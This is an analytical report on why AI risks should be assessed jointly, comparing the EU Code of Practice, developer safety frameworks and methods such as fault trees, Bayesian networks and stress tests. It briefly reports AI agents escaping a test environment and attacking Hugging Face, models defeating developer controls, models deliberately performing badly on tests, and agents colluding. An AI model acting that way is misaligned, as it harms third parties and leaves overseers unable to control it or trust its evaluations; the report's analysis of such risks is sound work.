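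But repairs can also cause outages. The global IT outage of July 2024 came from a faulty update to security software. The security company Palo Alto Networks usually announces fewer than five vulnerabilities a month, but in May 2026 it announced 26, most of which AI models had found. If one repair in 1,000 caused a serious outage (an invented rate), five repairs a month would cause one about every 17 years, and 26 a month would cause one about every three years. The Bank of England expects the error rate to rise too, because firms will have less time to test each repair. Whether AI makes finance safer therefore depends partly on how much testing staff can do.

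Evidence that AI calms markets is harder to find. Trading models that differ from one another could do so, since some would buy when others sell, but this is as speculative as the fear that they will all sell together. Some AI companies are also raising money by selling shares instead of borrowing, which leaves them with less debt to default on if their returns disappoint. Alphabet raised almost $85 billion this way in the second quarter of 2026.

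The Bank of England and the ECB both credit AI investment or optimism about AI with supporting growth in 2026, while conflict in the Middle East was raising energy prices. An assessor who studied only the energy shock would have expected weaker growth. But economies supported by AI investment would lose that support if the investment fell, and if energy prices were still high, they would face both problems at once.

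## What current AI assessments cover, and whether dramatic scenarios crowd out the rest

Central banks look at how AI risks interact because they are responsible for a whole financial system. AI developers and the EU's rules for the most advanced models start from a single model. Critics of this approach claim that developers' assessments leave out less dramatic harms and the links between harms, which anyone can check by reading the assessments. They also claim that worry about catastrophe draws attention, money and staff away from other risks. Testing that claim requires evidence about how people and institutions behave.

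### What the EU requires developers to assess

Under the EU AI Act, a systemic risk must be able to spread along the value chain, from a model's developer to the firms that build products on it and then to their customers. A flaw in one model can spread this way when a thousand products inherit it. The risk need not involve one harm leading to another.

The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to comply with the Act. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

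A developer that signs must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

A developer must also list other risks that its model could create and work out which are systemic. The Code's examples include risks to privacy, non-discrimination, public mental health, the environment and economic security, and the concentration of power. The Code therefore covers less dramatic harms, but a developer has to assess discrimination fully only if it concludes that its own model creates a systemic risk of it, whereas it has to assess the risk of a chemical attack in every case.

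Interactions come up at two points. One is when a developer decides whether a risk on its wider list is systemic. A characteristic that counts towards a yes is "Compounding or cascading: The risk can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions." This step doesn't affect the four compulsory risks, which the developer has to assess anyway.

Later, under Measure 4.1, the developer must determine whether each risk "and the overall systemic risk" are acceptable, so approving the risks one by one isn't enough. But the Code lets the developer choose the method, which the developer must then describe and justify, and the glossary has no entry for "overall systemic risk". A safety framework from August 2025 on the website of METR (2025) also judges each selected risk and then "overall systemic risk".

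Between these two points, the developer tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of each risk separately. An estimate can be a label such as "moderate", while the tiers that call for stronger safeguards depend on what the model can do. Nobody can add a moderate risk of manipulation to a second-tier cyber capability, so the overall verdict has to be a judgement. A careful developer could use it to ask whether a manipulation campaign would make a cyberattack more damaging, but a less careful one could conclude that the total risk is acceptable because each of the four risks is.

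The Code also applies to risks "stemming from the model", which makes some shared causes of failure hard to assess. If half of Europe's banks use one company's model and half use another's, and both models fail on the same inputs, neither company can discover this by testing only its own model. The Code does list interactions with other AI systems as a possible source of risk, along with a model's number of users and the vulnerability of its surroundings.

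### What the companies track

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of AI capability that could cause such harm: biological and chemical, cyber, and self-improvement.

A capability belongs on this list if it creates a risk that meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, and it must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021. It must also be "instantaneous or irremediable": people either feel it immediately or have no feasible way to repair it.

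A slow rise in unemployment would probably fail the last criterion, because governments can respond with benefits and training. A gradual change that nobody could reverse would still pass. OpenAI also studies "research categories", which don't meet the criteria but could still "cause or contribute to severe harm". They include a model's ability to act alone for long periods and its ability to undermine the safeguards placed on it.

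The framework describes one interaction in some detail. A model with strong cyber skills that can also act alone for long periods might get round OpenAI's technical controls, and OpenAI could then lose its ability to "track and mitigate all other risks". OpenAI published this 15 months before its agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, so recognising the interaction in a policy document was evidently not enough to prevent it.

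OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It still used the existing thresholds on 1 September, when it designated Astra its first model with Critical cyber capability, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It covers catastrophic risks, which Anthropic says include existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Its thresholds include AI that helps people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons, AI that can replace the rare experts needed to invent new ones, and AI that could sabotage an organisation that relies on it heavily.

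Another threshold concerns AI that automates research. Anthropic would consider it reached if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation had plausibly helped to double the rate of AI progress. Anthropic warns that all the other listed threats could then "develop very quickly", so this threshold involves an interaction between risks. The sabotage threshold does too, since the concern is that sabotage today could permanently raise the odds of a later catastrophe.

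Anthropic also publishes regular risk reports meant to assess the "overall level of risk". The August *Risk Report* (2026) is organised by threat. Its chapter on misaligned AI builds an argument from eight claims and ends with an "overall assessment of risk", but that assessment covers only one of the threats, misalignment in high-stakes settings.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* takes a similar approach. Its third version, from September 2025, sets "critical capability levels" for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, and models that might undermine human control.

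OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May to show how it complies with the EU Code and a Californian law on advanced AI. The framework covers all four of the Code's compulsory risks. Its definition of systemic risk includes a model's contribution to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, "arising from a single incident". If a model contributed to 20 unrelated incidents that each killed ten people, 200 people would die, but no incident would meet the death threshold. OpenAI could still count such a pattern because the definition also covers other foreseeable severe harms, but its only numerical test applies to single incidents.

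| Document | Risks it covers | What triggers action | Provisions on interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission: safety chapter of the Code | CBRN, loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation, plus any others the developer finds to be systemic | The developer finds a risk unacceptable, or expects that it soon will be | "Compounding or cascading" helps to identify systemic risks, and the developer judges the "overall systemic risk" |
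| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement, with further categories under research | At "High", safeguards before release; at "Critical", safeguards during development too | Cyber skills combined with autonomy could defeat the controls on other risks |
| OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework | The Code's four compulsory risks | The risk that remains after safeguards exceeds an acceptable level | OpenAI reviews the tiers "for each systemic risk category" |
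| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy | Thresholds include known and novel chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research | A model's capability or use crosses a threshold | Automated research could speed up the other threats, and risk reports assess the "overall level of risk" |

Developers have therefore considered some interactions between risks. The ones that OpenAI and Anthropic describe in these provisions involve the developer itself, as when a model defeats the developer's controls or speeds up its research. Developers are well placed to study those interactions, but much less able to judge whether job losses in one country would make people there more receptive to propaganda.

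### How manipulation left one list and joined another

A focus on severe harm can exclude other risks from an assessment, as OpenAI's treatment of persuasion shows. The first version of its framework had a Critical threshold for persuasion, which a model would reach if its content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, saying persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk.

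In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepted that much of the response to AI persuasion has to come from society, but didn't think this excused OpenAI from tracking it. His objection is stronger if risks interact. Persuasion may do much of its damage by making other harms worse, as when false messages send people out onto the roads during a power cut. A developer that asks only whether persuasion would itself kill thousands of people could miss this damage.

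Three months later, the EU Code made harmful manipulation one of its four compulsory risks. OpenAI's governance framework now includes it, but OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The Code requires measurable tiers for each compulsory risk, but OpenAI sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, CBRN and loss of control, and none for manipulation. The public document only summarizes the framework that the Code requires, so OpenAI may have given regulators more detail.

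OpenAI's choice of severe scenarios pushed a less dramatic risk off its list, and a legal code brought that risk back in a weaker form. This is one case at one company, but it suggests that whether dramatic scenarios crowd out other risks can depend on a few words in a definition, and that outside rules can partly reverse the effect.

### A wider map of the risks

Uuk and colleagues, including Kasirzadeh, provide an independent list of AI risks to compare these documents with. They searched academic databases for work on large-scale AI harm and found 1,781 documents. Three researchers separately screened the titles and abstracts and kept 86. From these they drew 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources of risk, such as unclear responsibility, difficulty in recognising harm, and the cumulative effects of ordinary practices.

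The Code's four compulsory risks correspond to about five of the 13 categories: control, warfare, security, information and democracy. Its wider list of examples brings the total to roughly 11. One exception is irreversible change, which the Code treats as a characteristic any risk might have. The other is governance, meaning regulators failing to keep up with AI, which an AI developer may not be the best judge of.

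The comparison shows what authors have written about, not which risks are large. Uuk and colleagues call their work purely descriptive and don't judge whether any of the risks is plausible. Their searches used phrases such as "existential risk" and "societal harm", so they would tend to miss work on harms that nobody had described in such terms. Uuk and colleagues conclude that systemic risks rarely have a single source and tend to be cumulative, and that links between them could make them more likely and more severe. These conclusions come from reading the literature, and nobody measured the links.

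The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, is broader than the company documents but still treats risks under separate headings. It sorts eight topics into three groups: malicious use (criminal use of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons), malfunctions (unreliable systems and loss of control), and systemic risks (labour markets and human autonomy). Four of the eight match the Code's compulsory risks.

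The report's 2025 edition also had a section on market concentration and single points of failure, which is a form of the common-cause problem. The 2026 edition has no such heading, but its overall scope is narrower because it concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. Headings are weak evidence of how well a report handles connections between risks, since an author can discuss them under any heading. They do show how the work was divided, and an expert who writes only the section on cyberattacks has less reason to think about unemployment.

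### Whether talk of catastrophe reduces concern about other harms

A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argues that warnings about extinction distract the public and politicians from harms such as biased decisions and false arrests.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments, with plans registered in advance, on 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits. The researchers compared how worried the groups were about different risks.

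In experiments, headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about AI's immediate harms, which concerned them much more than existential risks did. If talk of extinction easily displaced other worries, experiments this large should have detected it.

The result is strong evidence against the idea that hearing about one danger makes people care less about another. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, because participants read only a few headlines. Newspapers also have limited space, so a story about extinction may replace a story about a biased recruitment system. Readers would then not learn about the bias, and an experiment that gives people headlines and measures their reactions can't detect that.

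Institutions also have to divide limited time between risks. A person can become more worried about pandemics while remaining just as worried about discrimination, but an inspector can't spend the same hours on both. Hoes and Gilardi measured public concern but not budgets, staff or legal duties, where crowding out would do the most harm.

### Staff, money and legal duties

Crowding out should mean that less work gets done on other harms, not just that they receive a smaller share of the work. Suppose a regulator has 20 staff, ten of whom work on discrimination. After a frightening incident, the government expands it to 60 staff, 12 of whom work on discrimination. The share working on discrimination has fallen from half to a fifth, but the number has risen by two, possibly because of the scare.

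Evidence from AI companies suggests that work on severe scenarios can grow at the expense of model building. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. It is now moving more than 100 others and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that new monitoring at OpenAI adds about 20% in computing overhead, which leaves less computing power for training and customers. It isn't clear whether the teams that work on discrimination or privacy grew or shrank at either company.

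Organisations don't always prioritise severe scenarios either. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which had studied cyberattacks, biological threats and excessive AI autonomy, in late July 2026. OpenAI gave the team's biological and cyber work to other teams and kept its Preparedness Framework. The change could put risk specialists closer to the engineers who build the controls, but it also removed the one group whose job was to study all of these dangers together.

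A clearer example of a choice between the two kinds of risk came in February 2025, when the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would focus on the most serious risks, not on bias or freedom of speech. This fits the crowding-out claim, at least for that institute. It doesn't show that Britain as a whole does less about bias, because equality law still applies to employers. The government may also have had political reasons for the change that were unrelated to fear of catastrophe.

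The EU's AI Office, which oversees the Code, was already short of staff when the Code appeared. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They also warned that urgent deadlines left nobody with the job of tracking developments at the frontier of AI. With staff this scarce, extra work on one risk probably does delay work on another. The chairs' account doesn't show which risks get less attention, but it suggests that looking ahead is among the first tasks to suffer.

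Under the EU's AI Act, duties on developers of the most advanced models have applied since August 2025, while the EU has postponed duties on providers of recruitment systems, which the Act classes as "high-risk", until December 2027. This order looks like crowding out, but the Commission attributed the delay to late technical standards. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Leon Smith and colleagues, 2026) confirms that most of these standards were still working drafts early that year.

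### Gaps between separate rules

Kasirzadeh argues that governing the social and existential risks of AI through separate frameworks leaves gaps between them. An obvious reply is that AI developers' frameworks were never meant to cover every risk. Anthropic points out that its usage policy and societal impacts research address risks outside its scaling policy. The Code's preamble describes the safety chapter as one part of a larger body of EU law.

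Nannini and colleagues match nine types of AI agent to the rules their actions trigger under the AI Act and eight other sets of EU rules. An agent that ranks job applicants counts as high-risk under the Act and also falls under data protection law on automated decisions. An agent that writes code for a commercial product can fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, and one that gives investment advice falls under financial regulation. The law may therefore still protect job applicants when a developer leaves discrimination out of its catastrophe framework.

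This reply works well against the complaint that nobody deals with a particular harm, but less well against Kasirzadeh's argument, because having a regulator for each harm does not mean that any regulator covers their combination. Suppose an employer and a lender both use agents built on the same model, which misjudges people with irregular work histories. A labour inspector might find that some applicants lost job offers, and a bank supervisor that some borrowers lost loans. Each could treat the problem as minor without learning that the same people lost both, or that one model was responsible.

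EU law can make interactions between risks harder to notice because it separates a model from the systems that other firms build on it. Nannini and colleagues explain that a model's developer and the provider of an agent built on it may be different companies with different duties. Finance shows that a regulator can study interactions within its own sector, but even the Bank of England left AI's effects on jobs to later work.

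The AI Office is perhaps best placed to make such connections in Europe. Developers that sign the Code must report to it on the actual and expected uses of their models. But as of early 2026 the Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. Nannini and colleagues conclude that an agent provider's most basic task is to list all of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. Each provider would make this list to show that its own product complies with the law. A regulator that collected and compared the lists could see which hospitals, banks and employers depend on the same model.

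## Methods for assessing interacting AI risks together

If a regulator knows which hospitals, banks and employers depend on the same model, it knows where failures could be linked, but not how strong the links are or which to cut. Forecasters, engineers and bank supervisors have developed several methods for working this out.

Suppose a country's banks all use one AI provider to check payments for fraud. In any year, there is some chance of a long outage at the provider, of widespread false reports that banks are collapsing, and of a disruption that stops many payments for a week. A risk register could list each of these separately, and the methods differ in how they connect the entries.

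### Interaction maps and cross-impact matrices

An interaction map is a diagram of risks joined by arrows. A cross-impact matrix, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised for forecasting in the 1960s, adds a number for the strength of each arrow. The assessor needs a list of risks, an initial probability for each, and experts to judge how much each risk, if it happened, would change the probability of every other. Each risk in a pair can affect the other, so ten risks form 45 pairs and require 90 judgements.

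A computer then takes the risks in random order, decides by chance whether each one happens, and adjusts the probabilities of the rest before moving on. After thousands of rounds, the assessor compares how often each risk happened with its initial probability. A risk that looks modest by itself but sets off many others will stand out.

The numbers are easy to get wrong, however. Suppose experts put the chance of mass false reports at 20% a year and judge that a provider failure would raise it to 60%. If provider failures happen in 5% of years, false reports will happen in 22% of the rounds in which the computer processes the provider failure first (0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 60%) and in 20% of the other rounds. The overall rate is 21%. But if the experts' 20% already allowed for years with a provider failure, the extra percentage point comes from counting those years twice. A grid of pairs also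 has no cell for damage that two events cause only in combination. The method is better for finding links worth studying than for estimating their effect.

### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree works backwards from one unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could cause it, while an event tree works forwards from one failure to its possible consequences. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of both.

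To build a fault tree, an engineer needs a plan of the system and a failure rate for each part. The tree yields a list of "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the unwanted event. Suppose a bank has two fraud-checking systems. Each runs its own software, which fails in 2% of years, and both depend on the same AI provider, which fails in 5%. The minimal cut sets for losing both systems are the failure of both pieces of software and the failure of the provider alone. Both systems therefore fail together in about 5% of years, almost always because of the provider. Each system fails in about 7% of years, so multiplying the two rates as if the failures were independent would give only 0.5%.

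An event tree for the same bank would start with the provider's failure, then branch on whether staff switch to manual checks, whether false reports spread, and whether customers rush to withdraw money. The assessor gives each branch a probability and multiplies the probabilities along each path to get the chance of each ending. The number of endings doubles with every yes-or-no question, so ten questions lead to 1,024 endings.

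Both kinds of tree require someone to think of the failures in advance. Jackson and colleagues consider this a poor fit for language models, which work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. A tree also has no loops, so it cannot show how a rush of withdrawals at the end of a path feeds back into the false reports that started it.

### A Bayesian network with three events

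In a Bayesian network, the assessor draws an arrow from each event to the events it influences. The assessor then gives each event a table of probabilities based on the events that point to it, with one entry for each combination of those events happening or not happening. Software can then calculate the probability of any event, either overall or given that another has happened.

The table below does this for the payments example, with invented numbers. Provider failures happen in 5% of years and mass false reports in 20%.

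| What happens in the year | Chance of a payments disruption | Share of years, if the two are independent | Share of years, if a provider failure raises the chance of false reports to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1% | 76% | 78% |
| Provider failure only | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| False reports only | 0.5% | 19% | 17% |
| Both | 25% | 1% | 3% |
| Overall chance of a disruption | | 0.62% | 1.01% |

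An official who assessed the causes separately would add the ordinary chance of a disruption (0.1%), the part due to provider failures (5% × 5%, or 0.25%) and the part due to false reports (20% × 0.5%, or 0.1%). The total is 0.45%. The network gives 0.62% even if provider failures and false reports are independent, because it includes the 1% of years in which both happen.

False reports and provider failures may well not be independent, since customers whose cards have stopped working are more likely to believe that their bank has collapsed. In the last column, false reports still happen in 20% of years overall but coincide with a provider failure three times as often. The chance of a disruption is then 1.01%, more than twice the separate estimate.

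The network changes the value of precautions even more than it changes the total.

| Precaution | Reduction according to separate assessments | Reduction according to the network |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the chance of a provider failure | 0.125 percentage points | 0.42 percentage points |
| Halve the chance of false reports | 0.05 percentage points | 0.33 percentage points |
| Stop provider failures from setting off false reports | Not considered | 0.42 percentage points |

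Banks might achieve the last of these by agreeing on a trusted way to tell customers what has gone wrong. This would do as much good as halving the number of provider failures, although it would not prevent any of them. Someone assessing the three risks separately would have had no reason to propose it.

Networks become expensive as they grow. An event with ten possible causes needs a table of 1,024 probabilities, so modellers often assume that each cause acts by itself. If a provider failure alone leads to a disruption with probability p and false reports alone do so with probability q, the chance with both is then

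1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

With p at 5% and q at 0.5%, the formula gives 5.5% instead of 25%, and the overall chance of a disruption falls to 0.43%, because the shortcut removes the interaction that the network was meant to capture. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula for alternative ways into a computer system, where it is more reasonable because an attacker needs only one of them to work.

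A basic network also does not represent when events happen, so the 25% in the table has to be an average over all years with both events, including years when they happen months apart and hardly affect each other. Like a tree, a standard Bayesian network cannot contain a loop.

### Simulating loops and crowds

Jay Forrester developed system dynamics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1950s to study feedback loops. The modeller lists quantities that build up, such as unresolved incidents, and writes equations for what increases and decreases them. A computer then calculates each quantity week by week and plots it as a curve.

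Suppose that 18 cyber incidents arrive each week and a response team can close 20, but fatigue reduces that number by one for every 20 incidents left unresolved. After a burst of 30 extra incidents, the team closes 18.5 a week at first and clears the backlog in about 28 weeks. After a burst of 60, it closes only 17 a week, fewer than arrive, so the backlog keeps growing. The tipping point is a backlog of 40. Two unrelated bursts of 30 a month apart would also push the backlog past that point, although the team could have handled either one alone.

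The weakness is that the results depend on equations that may be guesses. If it took 30 unresolved incidents to make the team close one fewer incident, the tipping point would be 60.

Agent-based simulation replaces the overall equations with many individual agents (people, banks or AI systems), each following its own rules. The modeller chooses the rules and who can influence whom, runs the simulation many times and records how often a crisis develops. This can reveal effects that don't show up in averages. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) gave an example about riots that also applies to bank withdrawals. The first of 100 customers withdraws her money as soon as she sees a false report, the second once one other person has, the third once two others have, and so on, until all 100 have withdrawn. If the second customer waits for two others instead of one, only the first withdraws,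 although the customers' average caution has barely changed.

The same example shows why such simulations are hard to trust. A tiny change in one rule changes the outcome, and nobody has observed how millions of people and AI agents would behave in a banking panic. Reproducing a past crisis is only weak evidence that a simulation's rules are right, because quite different rules might have reproduced it too.

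### Joint stress tests and exercises

In a joint stress test, which is similar to the tests used for banks, the tester chooses a service, assumes that several failures happen at once, and works out whether the service could keep running with existing staff, money and equipment. This doesn't require probabilities. An exercise does the same with real people making the decisions. Either method should show what runs out first.

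Suppose a country has 60 specialists who can deal with digital emergencies. The provider failure would occupy 25 of them, the false reports 20 and the payments disruption 30. An assessor who checked every pair of emergencies would find no shortage, because any two need at most 55 people, but all three together need 75.

Testers can also assume that the service has failed and work backward to what could have caused it, as British bank supervisors require banks to do. This is useful for AI because it doesn't depend on a list of known hazards.

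A stress test covers only the combinations of risks that its designers chose, and it doesn't test the conditions they assume will hold steady. The Bank of England's AI scenario, for example, assumed that government bond markets would keep working. Participants also know they are in an exercise, so they may stay calmer than they would in a real crisis.

### What researchers have built for AI

Wisakanto and colleagues turned probabilistic risk assessment into a workbook for assessing one AI system at a time. Assessors go through the system's capabilities, its knowledge, its means of acting (such as internet access) and the parts of society it could harm. They imagine each item at its highest plausible level while holding the others fixed. This is an orderly way to find hazards, but it shares the central assumption of single-scenario assessment, that each risk can be assessed separately.

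The workbook partly makes up for this with an optional matrix that pairs features of the system. For each pair, assessors ask whether the two features together open a new route to harm or make an existing one worse. Larger groups of features have too many combinations to check, so assessors rely on known or imagined threats. One example is a system that combines strong reasoning, knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a network.

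Wisakanto and colleagues also list "propagation operators", which are ways a harm can spread or grow. In one of their examples, an AI system makes biased diagnoses. Small harms add up, the bias spreads as other healthcare providers adopt similar models, and doctors adapt their work to the systems until the bias is hard to remove. This comes closer than the other AI methods to following a harm through society. However, assessors usually have to judge these steps rather than calculate them, and the quicker versions of the assessment omit both the matrix and the operators.

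Murray and colleagues take a more quantitative approach. They build a separate model for each scenario and multiply how often someone attempts an attack, how likely it is to succeed and how much harm it does. Experts estimate these quantities with and without AI, using AI benchmark scores as a guide. A computer then draws thousands of values from the experts' ranges to calculate a range for the total (Monte Carlo simulation). One model can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

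Within a scenario, this method can represent a common cause. If an attacker's skill affects several steps, the modeller adds it to the network as a cause of each. But Murray and colleagues don't measure whether more people attempt an attack as success becomes more likely. Suppose AI is equally likely to double both the number of attacks and their success rate or to change neither. On average, each rises to 1.5 times its original level, and multiplying these averages gives 2.25 times the harm. The true average is 2.5 times, because the two increases always happen together.

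The method is meant for the four risks that must be assessed under the EU Code. Murray and colleagues don't claim that it works for "more diffuse risks that rely on cascading effects over time", such as labour market disruption.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In seven of the nine risk models, the AI systems of the time increased the expected damage. But human experts estimated AI's effect for only one kind, ransomware attacks on smaller firms. For the other eight, the researchers used a language model to simulate several experts with different backgrounds. The simulated experts may all overlook the same things, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of people. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

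Murray and colleagues considered a scenario in which criminals steal passwords and sell them to others, who may use them for ransomware attacks. They modelled the theft in detail but only roughly estimated the damage from the later attack, even though they had a separate model of ransomware. They suggest connecting such models in future. Since models of even these two closely related crimes remain unconnected, a model linking cyberattacks and unemployment is a long way off.

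Hammond and colleagues (2025) divide the risks that arise between AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. These categories help an assessor think of scenarios, such as agents sharing a forbidden message board, but they don't indicate how likely each scenario is.

None of these projects calculates how a risk in one domain, such as cyberattacks, changes a risk in another, such as manipulation. The numerical models connect steps within one scenario. Wisakanto and colleagues offer a way to think about wider links but do not measure them.

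Murray and colleagues identify one source of error that could affect every domain at once. Their estimates rely on tests of what AI models can do, and the tests may understate it, either because testers don't try hard enough or because a model deliberately performs badly. Every estimate would then be too low. They expect this possibility to matter more than any other number in their risk models, but leave analyzing it to future work.

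### What the 2026 workshop left unsolved

Jackson and colleagues, who include several of the people who developed these methods, drew on a workshop of 22 experts to list unsolved problems. They considered only cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and some forms of loss of control, not job losses or discrimination. Even within that scope, they found no agreement on which kind of diagram suits which risk.

They also report that most risk models treat their inputs as independent, an assumption that is "rarely justified". For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Adding such links doesn't always improve a risk model, though, because each one needs another uncertain number. A detailed model built on poor data can give what Jackson and colleagues call "a false sense of accuracy".

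Estimates of the total harm from AI are often closer to a minimum than a best estimate, because modellers can cover only some of the ways in which AI might do harm. Modellers also cannot check their results against past cases, because the catastrophes they model have not happened. The workshop's participants largely agreed that the field should build several imperfect models and compare them. If the models produce different estimates of the damage but the same precaution helps most in all of them, a government can still act on the result.

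### Narrowing down the combinations

The most obvious practical objection to assessing risks jointly is that just ten risks can form 1,013 groups of two or more. An assessor can avoid assessing most of these groups by starting with a function to protect instead of a list of dangers. For example, if the function is that people can pay for food and rent, with no interruption longer than two days, many combinations of AI risks would not affect it.

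The assessor next lists what the function depends on and marks anything that several parts share, such as an AI provider, a data centre or a team of specialists. A fault tree helps because its cut sets show single points of failure. The assessor will have to get much of this information from the banks and their suppliers, who may not know which model their software uses until someone requires them to find out.

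Screening pairs of risks is worthwhile only after that. For each of the 45 pairs, a small group can ask whether either risk would at least double the other's likelihood or the harm the other does to payments. At ten minutes a pair, this takes about a day. Screening pairs can miss trouble that appears only when three things happen together, as with the 60 specialists, so the group should also look at any larger set of risks that share a supplier or need the same responders.

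The few links that remain can go into a Bayesian network, or into a system-dynamics model if they form a loop. Everything else can stay in the register as a separate line. Wisakanto and colleagues also favour breadth, arguing that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

### Working with unreliable estimates

Experts may have little idea how much a provider failure would increase false reports. Murray and colleagues have experts estimate alone, discuss their reasons and revise their estimates, which are then averaged. They also tested one expert reviewer by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they gave him to check, and he objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single expert in cybersecurity, a field with unusually good records.

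Assessors can use arithmetic to catch some mistakes in experts' estimates. If experts say that false reports happen in 20% of years overall, in 60% of years with a provider failure and in 25% of years without one, at least one figure is wrong, because the last two imply an overall chance of at least 25%.

Arithmetic can also put bounds on a risk when experts can't agree on a link. In the payments example, suppose nobody knows how provider failures affect false reports. If the other numbers are right, the chance of a disruption must still lie between 0.43%, when the two never happen in the same year, and 1.41%, when every provider failure comes with false reports.

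The assessor can then change one number at a time to see which ones matter.

| Number the assessor changes | Range | Resulting chance of a disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of false reports in a year with a provider failure | 20% to 90% | 0.62% to 1.31% |
| Chance of a disruption if both happen | 10% to 50% | 0.56% to 1.76% |
| Chance of a disruption with false reports only | 0.25% to 1% | 0.97% to 1.10% |
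| Chance of a disruption with neither | 0.05% to 0.2% | 0.97% to 1.09% |

More research on the last two numbers would be a waste of effort. The first two describe how the risks interact, and separate assessments of each risk never require them.

The assessment can guide spending even without a precise estimate of the risk. The yearly chance of a disruption is 0.47% with both interaction numbers at the low end of their ranges and 2.4% with both at the high end. A report should therefore give the chance as between about 1 in 200 and 1 in 40 a year, not as 1.01%. Halving provider failures helps more than halving false reports at both ends of that range, so the government should fund it first if the two cost about the same.

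The assessor should finish with a stress test of the worst plausible combinations, because the probabilities don't show whether the country could cope. Those who run it should count actual people and equipment and assume that some are already busy. If the specialists run out in the test, training more or agreeing in advance which emergency comes first will help even if the network's numbers are wrong.

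### Who owns the result and when to revise it

Often no one is responsible for interactions between risks, even where each separate risk has a regulator. Starting with a function, such as payments, also helps with this problem, because the body responsible for keeping payments running can be responsible for every combination of risks that might stop them. Some functions, such as maintaining public trust in official information, have no such body, and a government would have to name one.

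The owner needs information that companies may not want to give. Jackson and colleagues report a workshop proposal that AI developers build basic risk models and outside evaluators check and extend them. An organisation that sells services to a developer should not also audit that developer's models. Participants also wanted legal protection for companies that disclose a risk before they have fixed it, and an independent body to collect reports. Their example was NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which arose from companies' reluctance to share data directly with regulators.

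A yearly review may be too slow for AI. The workshop's participants generally preferred to revise a risk model when the evidence changes, for instance when a developer releases a much more capable system or someone documents a new kind of attack. This is easier if the risk model's owner keeps a list of the assumptions behind each number. Such a list would have included, for example, AISI's judgement that its test agents could safely have internet access, which it had made with earlier AI models in mind.

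The owner can also update these estimates after an incident. Suppose the owner gives the experts' 60% chance of false reports during a provider failure the same weight as five observed failures, three of them with false reports. If the provider then fails without false reports, the estimate falls to three in six, or 50%. If the overall chance of false reports stays at 20%, the chance of a disruption falls from 1.01% to 0.92%, so one such incident should make the owner only slightly less worried.

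### When a single-scenario assessment is enough

This modelling is often unnecessary. Suppose that in the payments example a provider failure didn't cause false reports, and that the chance of a disruption when both occurred was 5.4%, about what the two would contribute separately. The network would then give 0.43%, and the sum of 0.45% would be close enough.

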